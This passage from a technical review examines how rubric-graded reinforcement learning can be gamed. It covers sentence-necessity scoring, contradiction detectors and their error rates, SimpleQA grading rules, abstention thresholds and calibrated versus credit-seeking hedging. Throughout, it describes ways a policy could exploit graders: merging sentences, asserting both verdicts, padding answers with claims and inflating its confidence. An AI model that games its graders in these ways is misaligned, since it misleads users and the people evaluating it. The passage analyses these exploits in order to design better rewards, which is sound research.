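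The sentence-removal test can't show whether a reader would miss the deleted sentences, because it measures the loss with the same rubric. Coverage hardly fell as the researchers deleted the first 40 percent of the 723 units in their sample, starting with those that FORK had labelled unnecessary. When they began instead with units that the judge had directly labelled unnecessary, coverage declined gradually from the start. FORK is therefore good at finding sentences that the rubric doesn't reward.

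Asking a judge directly doesn't give a dependable answer either. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the training judge's correlation with the majority verdict of three frontier models was 0.70 for factual correctness and 0.85 for holistic preference, but only 0.53 for necessity. The best of the five candidate judges reached 0.58. The precision figures in the results table also come from direct judgments of this kind, made by GPT-5.4, so they are less certain than the coverage figures.

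### Counting sentences

FORK gives every unit the same weight. A sentence that gives a dangerous dose lowers precision as much as a needless remark does, and a sentence that is both false and needless is penalized no more than one that is only needless. The score therefore rewards the policy for writing fewer bad sentences, but gives no extra reward for avoiding harmful ones.

A policy might also learn to write longer sentences. Suppose the ankle answer contained its two correct sentences and an unnecessary third, "Many people notice this after a cast comes off." Two of the three units would count, so precision would be 2/3 and F1 would be 0.63. If the policy used "and" to join the third sentence to the one about gravity, the combined unit would still count as necessary and correct. Precision would rise to 1 and F1 to 0.75, although the answer would contain the same information. Joining sentences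 works less well for false statements, since one error makes the whole unit incorrect.

This is an inference from the formula. No experiment has shown a policy doing it, but one result is consistent with it. In the version that asks the judge directly about necessity, the researchers also tried splitting answers at line breaks, which can produce larger units. The trained policy's answers then averaged 5,775 characters, compared with 4,312 when answers were split into sentences, and its win rate was lower. Smaller units, such as FActScore's atomic facts, would make merging harder but require more checks per answer.

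Checking units one at a time can also miss contradictions. The judge is instructed not to mark a unit wrong just because a neighboring one is. If an answer says in one sentence that the software update caused the laptop's fault and in another that it didn't, the judge can fail the false sentence only if it can identify it. When nothing in the question shows which is true, the judge may be unable to confirm either sentence, and no step in the method compares the two for consistency.

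## Contradictory statements within one answer

A judge can recognize a contradiction without knowing which statement is false. In the laptop example, it only has to notice that the update can't have both caused and not caused the fault. A consistency check can therefore work on questions where a fact check can't confirm either statement. But the check needs a definition of contradiction that excludes answers that reasonably mention two possibilities.

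### What counts as a contradiction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wrote such a definition for a judge model. Two statements in an answer contradict each other when all of these conditions hold:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They apply under the same conditions, at the same time and with the same way of measuring.
- They can't both be true.
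- The answer still presents both as true, without withdrawing either one or treating it as only a possibility.

The judge must also point to the two passages. In one of the paper's examples, an answer derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution and then gives x = 5 as the final result.

Four other kinds of answer look similar because they also mention both sides:

| Kind of answer | Example | Why it isn't a contradiction |
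|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "If the laptop charges once you remove the update, the update caused the fault. If not, it didn't." | The two verdicts apply under different conditions |
| Corrected | "I said the update caused this, but the charger's light is off, so it didn't." | The answer withdraws the first verdict |
| Reported disagreement | "The manufacturer blames the update, but a repair guide says it's harmless." | Both reports can be accurate |
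| Uncertain | "The update may have caused this, but I can't rule out the cable." | The answer commits to neither verdict |

Wang and colleagues explicitly say that conditions, corrections and uncertainty aren't contradictions. Their list doesn't mention disagreeing sources, but the definition excludes them too, unless the answer endorses both. A single wrong answer isn't a contradiction either.

These exclusions protect honest answers, but a policy could also exploit them. An answer that gives one verdict and then corrects it to the opposite passes the consistency check, and a judge that accepts any mention of the right verdict would give it the points whichever verdict is right. The judge therefore also has to ignore verdicts that the answer has withdrawn.

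### How often models contradict themselves

Wang and colleagues tested 25 models on 2,415 questions about images, such as charts, puzzles and scanned text. Each model answered once in a "thinking" mode, with extended reasoning before the answer, and once without it. On average, a judge found contradictions in 2.74 percent of answers. They chose questions that tend to provoke bad answers, so contradictions may be rarer in ordinary use.

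Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, contradicted itself in 26.9 percent of answers without thinking and 34.5 percent with thinking, compared with 0.75 and 0.14 percent for GPT-5.5. These rates exclude contradictions within stray reasoning that a model exposed in its answer, because the researchers recorded those as a separate fault.

The low rates are uncertain because the judges may have flagged contradictions that weren't there. The researchers compared several judges with human labels on 2,500 other answers. The judges' F1 scores were above 90 percent for exposed reasoning but 56.1 to 62.5 percent for contradictions. Even the judge with the best contradiction score was right in 53.7 percent of the cases it flagged. That test was harder than average because it deliberately included disputed cases. Still, false alarms could account for much of a measured rate of 1 percent, though they are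 less likely to explain a rate of 27 percent.

### Why a checklist can miss a contradiction

A rubric judge usually sees the whole answer, but each criterion covers only one thing. If one criterion requires a statement that the update was at fault and another requires a statement that it wasn't, an answer can meet both by including the first statement in its opening paragraph and the second three paragraphs later, because no step in the grading compares them.

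More careful grading doesn't necessarily catch contradictory answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded answers that falsely claimed to meet the rubric, and required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. This exposes an empty claim of success, but a contradictory answer contains text the judge could quote for either verdict. A developer could also ask the judge to quote any text that conflicts with the criterion, which would take little extra computation.

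*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the judge only the context each criterion needs, to prevent shortcuts. The judge would miss a contradiction if it saw only one of the conflicting sentences. When combining the scores, the method separately handles some serious faults, including repetitive text and language switching, and a developer could add contradictions to that list.

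Some rubrics include an item on consistency, but it rarely carries much weight. Mahmoud and colleagues quote one that requires an answer to contain "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions". It belongs to a category of correctness checks that makes up 3.6 percent of the weight in their RubricHub sample and 7.8 percent in HealthBench, or about 0.7 and 1.6 points on a 20-point rubric. Even if the whole category concerned contradictions, an answer could lose less there than the 2 points that the contradictory laptop answer gains on average.

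An answer with a medical error has already failed that item, so adding a contradiction costs nothing more.

### Comparing claims in pairs

A separate consistency check can split the answer into self-contained claims, pair those about the same subject, and ask a judge whether both claims in each pair can be true under the same conditions. If the judge finds a conflict, the check lowers the score.

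Checking every pair of claims in an answer for contradictions takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, where n is the number of claims. In the self-distillation study by Rezaei and colleagues, GRPO training increased the number of claims per answer from about 16 to 38, which would raise the number of comparisons from about 120 to 703. At 38 claims per answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt, a full check would take more than 11,000 comparisons per prompt.

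Sorting claims by subject removes most of the pairwise comparisons. Forty claims have 780 pairs, but if they divide evenly among eight subjects, only 80 pairs share a subject. However, two conflicting claims may end up in different groups because they use different words. Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare only the claims that earned credit with the rest of the answer, since those claims raised the reward.

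Fewer comparisons also mean fewer false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent. An answer with no contradictions would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the judge checked 80 pairs, and would almost certainly have one if it checked 703.

Testing statements in pairs can also miss conflicts among three statements. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says an image has six circles, that three are on the left, and that four are on the right. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't.

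The alternative is to give the judge the whole answer and ask whether any statements in it conflict. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with documents that average about 38 sentences. Its method asks the model to list the inconsistent sentences, deletes them from the document, and repeats until the model finds no more. A final prompt then removes from the list any sentences the model no longer considers inconsistent.

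This prompting method found the conflicting sentences more reliably than the others tested, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a conflict. Tan and colleagues measure precision as well as recall, because a detector could get perfect recall by listing every sentence in the document.

### How accurate current detectors are

Early research on contradictions mostly compared pairs of sentences, according to Tan and colleagues. The 2024 dataset ContraDoc extended the task to whole documents by inserting contradictions into news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages. Tan and colleagues also cite psychological studies from the early 1990s in which readers struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages were far apart.

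*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,646 items from ContraDoc and ROSCOE, a set of step-by-step reasoning with labelled contradictions. Five were "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability without writing any text, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of contradictory items a model flags and the share of other items it leaves alone. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.1 percent, and the decision models scored between 58.5 and 73.3 percent. GPT-6 Sol did better at finding false facts (81.6 percent) and conflicts with a supplied source (82.7 percent).

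Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. Together with the F1 scores in the same results, it implies that GPT-6 Sol missed about 37 percent of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the other items. At those rates, if 3 percent of a policy's answers contained contradictions, GPT-6 Sol would correctly flag about 19 of every 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 89.

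Raising the confidence threshold might not help much, because GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90 percent confidence to 69 percent of its wrong verdicts across all the error types in the study. Passing uncertain items to another decision model improved accuracy on three other error types but not on contradictions.

Cost is less of an obstacle. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts cost about a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, checking each of the roughly one million answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run once would cost about $2,700. The most accurate decision model was also the cheapest and would check them for about $16. These estimates are rough because the price depends on the length of the text.

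Models seem to detect contradictions far more often when they reason before answering. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of imaginary places, asking them to work out how two places were related or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15 percent of cases, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, reported it in 98.95 percent. Every set was contradictory, though, so a model that always reported an inconsistency would have scored 100 percent.

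*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports a similar difference among open-weight models. Five models tuned to follow instructions scored zero on detecting contradictions in a chain of statements, apparently because they completed the chain instead. Two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, did almost as badly. Models tuned for reasoning did better, but none reached 95 percent. A rubric judge could overlook a conflict for a similar reason, since its task is to check the criteria.

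Tests that use inserted contradictions may not represent the contradictions that models write. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests systems that review research papers, human raters found that 34 percent of the inserted contradictions didn't flow naturally in the surrounding text, which may make them easier to spot. *RankJudge* (2026) creates subtler cases across the turns of a conversation, for example by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". Training could favor subtle contradictions, because a policy would lose reward only for those that the detector catches.

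### What a flagged contradiction should cost

A grader can deduct a fixed number of points for a contradiction, withhold the credit for the conflicting claims, or give the whole answer zero. Suppose the laptop rubric is worth 20 points and an answer has earned 14, including 5 for the verdict. The last column is for a detector that wrongly flags 9 percent of consistent answers, as GPT-6 Sol did.

| Response to a flag | Score after a flag | Average loss from false alarms for a consistent answer |
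|---|---|---|
| Deduct 4 points | 10 | 0.36 |
| Withhold the 5 points for the verdict | 9 | 0.45 |
| Give the whole answer zero | 0 | 1.26 |

Withholding credit is usually the most sensible of these, because it removes what the contradiction could have gained and leaves credit for the rest. In the laptop example, a policy that asserts both verdicts would keep the 5 points only when the detector misses the conflict, which averages about 1.8 points at GPT-6 Sol's miss rate. Asserting only the likelier verdict averages 2.7 points after accounting for false alarms, so even an imperfect detector makes the single verdict the better choice.

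A weaker detector might not remove the incentive to contradict. One of the decision models, jev, missed 49 percent of the contradictions in ContraDoc and 81 percent in ROSCOE. At an 81 percent miss rate, asserting both verdicts would average about 4 points, and the incentive would remain.

Withholding credit for contradictory claims has no effect when neither claim earned any. For example, an answer might give two different doses of a drug that the rubric doesn't mention. That conflict could harm a patient more than one about a rubric item, but only deducting points or giving the whole answer a zero would penalize it.

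### Graders that reject a second answer

Contradictions are easier to penalize when the grader has the right answer, because it can compare each claim with that answer instead of with every other claim. Checking n claims then takes at most n comparisons.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions that each have a single answer. A judge model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer in any way is marked incorrect, even if the contradiction is hedged.

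One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too. A policy therefore can't earn credit by naming several players.

The researchers disagreed with the judge on only two of the 300 graded replies they read. The judge did far better than the detectors above, but its task is easier because the replies are short and it has the answer.

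In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the questions and the grading instructions. They ran the original grader ten times on the same replies, with high randomness, and examined the replies with the most inconsistent grades. Hedged replies were among the recurring problems. Under the new instructions, a reply may mention several candidates if it gives one as its final answer, and the grader marks that one. If it gives no final answer, it counts as not attempted.

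Some other graders keep the stricter rule, and some relax it. *SimpleVQA* (2025), a test with images, still marks a reply as incorrect if it adds a wrong name to the right ones. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) also rejects a reply that "adds a false claim". Haas and colleagues' grader ignores extra information that doesn't contradict the reference. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is more lenient still. It accepts any reply that "matches, implies or covers" the right answer and ignores the surrounding explanation.

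The table applies three of these rules to an example from the SimpleQA instructions, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The grades in the last row and last column are interpretations of the rules, except for the 2025 rule on commitment, which is stated explicitly.

| Reply | Wei and colleagues | Haas and colleagues | *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* |
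|---|---|---|---|
| "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Probably correct |
| Offers three possible pairs, including the right one, and doesn't choose | Incorrect | Not attempted | Probably correct |
| Mentions a wrong pair as possible, then settles on the right one | Incorrect on a strict reading | Correct | Probably correct |

The change in the second row affects the score. SimpleQA's F-score is 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Listing candidates without choosing now counts as unattempted, which adds 1 to the denominator, whereas an incorrect answer adds 2. It still earns no credit, so naming every possibility isn't rewarded. The newer rule also fits the definition of contradiction better, since someone who offers three possibilities hasn't asserted all of them.

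A rubric could use the same rule for any criterion with a known answer. The laptop item would then require the answer to commit to the correct verdict and not assert the opposite anywhere else. This resembles examiners' rules against contradiction, and it wouldn't affect useful checks or warnings elsewhere in the answer. But it wouldn't catch contradictions about anything the reference doesn't cover.

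### Whether rubric training increases contradictions

No published study appears to have measured whether training on rubric scores makes models contradict themselves more often. Researchers have documented longer answers and more false claims, but an increase in contradictions is still only a prediction based on the incentive.

The closest studies did not directly measure contradictions within an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues counted incorrect claims without checking whether they conflicted with correct ones. During training, the share of correctness criteria that their policy met, including any about contradictions, rose slightly from 36.2 to 39.1 percent. That gives no sign of a surge in contradictions, but the category is too broad to rule one out. *Rubric Dropout* measured how much two judges disagreed about the same answers. *OPD Before RL* describes exploitation that consisted of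 false claims that an answer had met the rubric.

Wang and colleagues did measure contradictions before and after reinforcement learning, but their reward was for a correct final answer, with no list of items to satisfy. They trained two models that answer without extended thinking, once with this reward alone and once with added penalties for four faults, including repetition and contradiction. These are the shares of answers with each fault:

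| Training | Contradictions, 4B model | Contradictions, 8B model | Repetition, 4B model | Repetition, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 9.7% | 33.0% | 25.3% |
| Correctness only | 13.8% | 9.9% | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Correctness with penalties | 11.0% | 10.9% | 18.8% | 15.2% |

Rewarding correctness alone made repetition much more common but barely changed how often answers contradicted themselves. With about 2,400 test questions, chance could explain differences of less than a point. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning by itself doesn't increase contradictions. It is little evidence about the effect of rubric rewards, because a grader that checks one final answer gives no credit for a second verdict elsewhere in the text.

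The penalties cut repetition sharply, but their effect on contradictions was inconsistent. The penalty was 0.02 for a contradiction and 0.05 for repetition, where a correct answer earns 1. Even a tiny penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, so 0.02 isn't necessarily too small.

Poor detection of contradictions may matter more. In the researchers' test, only 60 percent of the contradictions flagged by the model that assigned the penalties were real. During training, that model scored a random 60 percent of the answers. Wrong answers already received zero, so contradictions did not lower their reward.

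The rates before training make the prediction more plausible. Lyu and colleagues found exploitable junk so rarely in the model's answers that they had to plant it before reinforcement learning could reinforce it. Contradictions are much more common. If 1 percent of answers contain one, a group of 16 has about a 15 percent chance of including at least one such answer. Many of these contradictions won't concern anything the rubric rewards, but training would have some examples to reinforce.

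Longer answers give a model more chances to contradict itself by accident, so an increase in contradictions wouldn't be enough to confirm the prediction. Going from 16 claims to 38 raises the number of pairs of claims almost sixfold. If each pair had the same small chance of conflict, contradictions would increase by about as much even if they weren't rewarded.

A better experiment would train two policies on the same questions and rubrics but with different judges. The first policy's judge would credit any mention of the right verdict, while the second's would require the answer to commit to it. If crediting any mention causes the contradictions, the first policy should contradict itself more often, especially about the verdicts that earn points.

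## Honest uncertainty and hedging for credit

If a judge credits only a committed verdict, an answer gains nothing by contradicting itself. But sometimes the evidence doesn't support a verdict, and a good answer then has to express doubt. The judge can't tell from a single "probably" whether that doubt is real or was added only to earn credit.

The difference between **calibrated hedging** and **hedging for credit** shows up over many answers. In calibrated hedging, claims worded as doubtful are wrong more often than claims worded as certain. Suppose a policy writes "certainly" with 100 claims, of which 95 are true, and "possibly" with 100 others, of which 40 are true. A reader can use those words to decide what to check. In hedging for credit, the wording doesn't track the chance of error, and the answer avoids a choice that the evidence supports. If 70 claims in each group were true, the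 words wouldn't help the reader decide what to check.

Calibration usually means that, for example, claims stated with 70 percent confidence are true 70 percent of the time. Few answers give percentages, so often we can only apply a weaker test, which is whether claims worded with more doubt are wrong more often.

Detecting a hedge doesn't identify which kind it is. *Jagged Judges* defines hedging to include counterarguments ("a repair guide disagrees"), statements of uncertainty ("I'm not sure") and caveats ("this assumes your charger works"), although only the last of these examples gives the laptop's owner something to test. The definition works well enough for its original purpose, which was to evaluate how directly models argue for political positions. But a developer who turned it into a negative criterion would penalize all three sentences alike.

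Judges applying the definition changed their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging only 0.1 percent of the time when the researchers repeated the same request. But when the researchers repeatedly told them, falsely, that three reviewers disagreed, the judges changed 54 percent of their verdicts, and nine in ten of those changes were to "hedged". A verdict that stays the same when the request is repeated is therefore weak evidence that the judge has a firm basis for it, and no evidence that the hedge was unjustified.

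### A settled fact, a moral question and a diagnosis

How much doubt an answer should express depends on the question. These invented answers show the contrast:

| Question | Honest answer | Answer hedged for credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Will antibiotics cure my cold?" | "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses." | "Antibiotics may help some people, although others notice no difference." |
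| "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | "People disagree, mainly about how much animal suffering should count. There is strong evidence that pigs and cattle feel pain." | "There are good points on both sides, and animals may or may not feel pain." |
| "My calf is sore and swollen two weeks after my cast came off. What is it?" | "It may be a strained muscle, but it could be a blood clot. Get it checked today." | "It could be a strain, a clot or an infection. You may want to rest it or see a doctor." |

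The evidence on antibiotics for colds is settled, so expressing doubt about whether they work misleads the reader. A useful caveat would be that bacterial infections sometimes follow a cold, so someone who gets worse should see a doctor.

The moral question has no answer key, so nobody can count how often a policy's moral verdicts are right. But the policy can still commit to the factual claims in its answer. Whether it should also take a side depends partly on the request. *Jagged Judges* used only political prompts that pose a position neutrally, such as asking for the evidence for and against it, because hedging is reasonable there. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, including the opposing arguments may be unhelpful.

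Rubrics can reward two-sided answers regardless of the evidence. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric it classifies as hackable. The rubric is for a recommendation and awards 5 points for at least ten pros and 5 for at least ten cons. It doesn't require the pros and cons to be relevant or distinct, and it doesn't require the answer to recommend anything.

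In the calf example, the cause is uncertain but the right action is clear. The honest answer hedges the diagnosis but commits to a same-day check, while the other answer hedges both the diagnosis and the action. Crediting any mention of a clot would score the two answers equally, and requiring a single diagnosis would penalize the honest one. The most useful criterion is therefore about the action.

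### Does doubtful wording track errors?

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) studied questions where a model has two sources, retrieved facts and its own knowledge, and either can be wrong. They used 675 questions, each with four versions of the retrieved facts: correct, incomplete, wrong, and correct mixed with wrong.

Their system first has the model write short notes about what it knows, in six separate runs. A note that appears in all six is more likely to be true than one that appears once. A small trained network uses this frequency and other signals to estimate how reliable each note is, and the system converts the estimate into "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". The model then reads the notes and the retrieved facts and answers in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

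The table shows how often the "as far as I know" claim was right, grouped by the wording that the model used:

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or certain | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
| No hedge word | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

In both models, accuracy fell as the wording became more doubtful, which is calibrated hedging as defined above. The gap between Qwen's two doubtful groups could partly be chance, because both groups are small and the same question can appear up to four times.

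A bigger weakness is that Qwen used none of these phrases in about two-thirds of its answers. Readers tend to take a plain statement as confident, but Qwen's plain statements were right far less often than those it marked as confident.

The hedges also came from a component trained on labeled examples, so these figures don't show that models choose such words well on their own. But the hedges were useful, because when the researchers labeled every note "I am confident", the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama.

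### Naming two answers honestly

The two-part answers look like an attempt to earn credit either way. When the retrieved facts were wrong, Qwen's output included the correct name on 63.6 percent of questions, compared with 3.4 percent when a simpler prompt asked for one short answer. A judge that accepts any mention of the right name would therefore score the two-part format much higher.

An answer can name both candidates and still be honest. "The retrieved page names Lima, but as far as I know it's Bogotá" isn't a contradiction, because it attributes each city to a different source. It also gives the user a reason to check.

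The warnings were also informative. With Qwen, the system flagged a conflict on 76.9 percent of questions when the retrieved facts were wrong and 12.7 percent when they were right. When the facts were wrong, wrong answers without a warning fell from 69.2 percent under the simpler prompt to 11.1 percent with Qwen, and from 26.4 to 14.1 percent with Llama. Pham and Tran didn't test whether people notice the warnings or act on them.

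When a task calls for one answer, a separate step picks the candidate most likely to be right, and abstains unless that candidate's estimated probability is above one half. The system therefore can't avoid choosing by listing a second name.

### Answering only above a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the model's instructions, along with the penalty for an error, which is t ÷ (1 − t) points. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Unlike ordinary negative marking, these instructions specify how confident the model should be before it answers.

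For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for this threshold, which is a misprint.) If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected score is zero at p = 0.75. A model that is 90 percent sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6. In the laptop example, a policy with 60 percent confidence should therefore say "I don't know." With t = 0.5 and a penalty of 1, it should give its verdict, which earns 0.2 points on average.

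Other scoring schemes set a threshold in the same way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for an error, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 80 percent. *I-CALM* (2026) deducts 1 point for an error but awards 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering is the better choice only when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.4, where p is the model's confidence, or above 70 percent. Its prompt then asks a model that answered "I don't know" for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. Neither earns points, so the user can still see a doubtful answer without the model being rewarded for including it.

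The threshold works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found little sign of this in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

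Without the added line, all 12 would have scored higher at t = 0.75 by abstaining on everything. Frontier models seem to do somewhat better. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they also scored below a model that always abstains.

Moon's tests used a newer version of the rule, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The threshold is the same. The new scores are the old ones rescaled and shifted, so GRPO would compute identical advantages from both.

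A model that follows the rule exactly can still score badly if it is overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted a 77 percent chance that it had completed its tasks, but it succeeded on 22 percent. If it gave that estimate for every task and followed a threshold of 0.75, it would never abstain and would average 0.22 − 3 × 0.78 = −2.12 points per task.

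Training may help, but the caution a model learns can be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using estimates of its accuracy on each question. The model answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, when it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 90 percent. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction also undid its caution.

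### Answers with many claims

The threshold rule assumes that each response is right, wrong or an abstention, but a long answer can be mostly right. Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination counts an output as an error if it contains any falsehood, and under that standard the rule would be very severe on long answers. Suppose each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then entirely correct 77 percent of the time, and one with six claims 74 percent. At t = 0.75, the policy should stop after five claims, even if the question needs more. An answer with 38 claims, the average after GRPO in Rezaei and colleagues' study, would be entirely correct only 14 percent of the time.

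Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem but encourages padding again. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, adding any claim that is more than 75 percent likely to be true raises the score on average, even if the claim is as obvious as "the calf is part of the leg". The reward would also need to test whether each claim is necessary.

A threshold also handles rare dangers badly. Suppose the sore calf has an 85 percent chance of being a strain and a 15 percent chance of being a clot. Under the same scoring, "it's a strain" earns 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.40 points on average, and "it's a clot" loses 2.40. The policy scores best by naming the strain and leaving out the clot, even though the possibility of a clot should send the patient to hospital. "It could be a clot" is true in both cases, but if the judge credits every true "could be", the policy can earn points by listing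 any possible disease.

The rule also can't score "probably", which is neither a flat answer nor an abstention. A scoring rule for stated confidence, such as the Brier score, can. Under the Brier score, a claim stated with confidence c loses (1 − c)² if it is true and c² if it is false. If a policy's real estimate is 60 percent, its expected loss is 0.24 for stating 60 percent, 0.25 for stating 50 percent and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so it does best by reporting that estimate. The Brier score can apply to each claim in a long answer, but someone still has to decide which claims the answer should include.

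There is less research on training models to express doubt in long answers than on training them to abstain from short ones. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* describes one method. It splits a model's own answers into fragments, each a single statement or reasoning step, and uses known correct information to find the wrong ones. It then deletes the wrong fragments or replaces them with "Unsure from Here", and trains the model on the edited answers. A developer can adjust a threshold to get more complete answers or more accurate ones. The researchers applied the method to four open models, covering biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine.

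This gives the model examples to imitate, so it doesn't reward adding claims that might match a rubric. A reader may not know that a fragment has been deleted, while "Unsure from Here" shows where to start checking. But the marker doesn't distinguish a 70 percent chance of being right from a 20 percent chance.

### Penalties that teach false confidence

Deducting points for hedging can do more harm than the hedging did. In the laptop example, the policy is 60 percent sure of its verdict. If the judge credits the verdict that an answer leans towards, "the update probably caused this" and "the update caused this" both average 3 points. Because the two answers are tied, even a small deduction for the hedge, such as 0.1 points, makes the flat assertion score higher on average. Training would then remove "probably" without making the verdict any more likely to be right.

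Rewards can also inflate confidence without penalizing hedges, if they pay more for true claims than they charge for false ones. Pham and Tran's confidence formula is a mild case. A true and useful note stated with confidence c earns 2 × [1 − (1 − c)²], and a false one costs c². If the note has probability p of being true, and any true version of it would be useful, the confidence that earns the most on average is

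c = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

A useful note with an even chance of being true therefore gets a stated confidence of 67 percent. The system uses "I am confident" at 80 percent or above, so it uses the phrase for any useful note with at least a two in three chance of being true. If truth and falsehood carried equal weight, the stated confidence would equal the real chance of being true. If false notes weren't penalized, the best stated confidence would be 100 percent for any note with some chance of being true. A rubric that rewards confident wording and doesn't penalize errors would create the same incentive.

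In the 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics could favor confident-sounding answers to ambiguous questions because they discouraged answers from qualifying themselves. The rule has an understandable purpose, since disclaimers and self-assessments can be filler or a way to influence the judge. But it could also penalize a useful warning such as "I may be wrong about the dose," which could stop someone from taking too much.

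Aich and colleagues consider it a flaw in a rubric to mark down reasonable caveats or uncertainty when the user's request doesn't rule them out. Their taxonomy of rubric failures, developed from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, lists this as one sign that a rubric grades the wrong thing or makes needlessly narrow demands. The condition about the user's request matters because a user who asks for a single word has ruled out most caveats.

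Finding such flaws automatically is difficult. The researchers deliberately damaged good rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say there was none. It was right 56.7 percent of the time. It recognized only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and only a third of those it called misaligned had that fault. A developer who uses a model to find criteria that penalize honest uncertainty should therefore expect many false alarms.

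Some evidence indicates that later stages of training make models more confident without making them more accurate. In all four model families that Moon examined, confidence on multiple-choice questions rose further above accuracy during the preference training that followed supervised fine-tuning. The gap grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The study didn't train any of these models on a rubric that penalized hedging, so it doesn't show what such a penalty would do. It does suggest that developers shouldn't assume a model can express more confidence without overstating its accuracy further.

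At best, precision rewards neither encourage nor discourage hedging. FORK checks hedged claims as strictly as unhedged ones, so an honest "may" adds no reward. Where the evidence is unsettled, a rubric can reward honest uncertainty with a criterion such as "makes clear that the cause of the swelling needs a scan to confirm". For the question about colds, the criterion would instead require a plain no.

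### Checking a policy's hedges

To test whether a policy's wording matches its accuracy, a developer can collect a few hundred claims from its answers, group them by how certain they sound and measure the accuracy of each group. Plain statements need a separate group, as the Qwen results show. The test should leave out trivial claims, because a policy could make its confident group look accurate by filling it with statements that nobody doubts. If the policy hedges everything, the test has no confident group for comparison, and the reader learns nothing from the hedges.

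A developer can test whether answers become more definite when the evidence is decisive by asking the same question with and without a decisive fact. The laptop user might add, "It charges every time I remove the update and stops every time I reinstall it." A policy that responds to evidence should then drop the "probably". If it gives the same balanced answer to both versions, its hedging doesn't depend on the evidence about the laptop. Pham and Tran's four versions of each question work similarly and can also reveal the opposite fault, an answer that stays confident when its source is wrong.

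Individual caveats can be judged with a version of the sentence-removal test, in which a caveat passes if removing it would change what the reader does. "If you take blood thinners, ask your surgeon first" clearly passes, while "Everyone heals differently" usually fails. A caveat about the answer's reliability can also pass if it leads the reader to check a dose or get a second opinion, but it would soon stop having that effect if it were attached to every answer.
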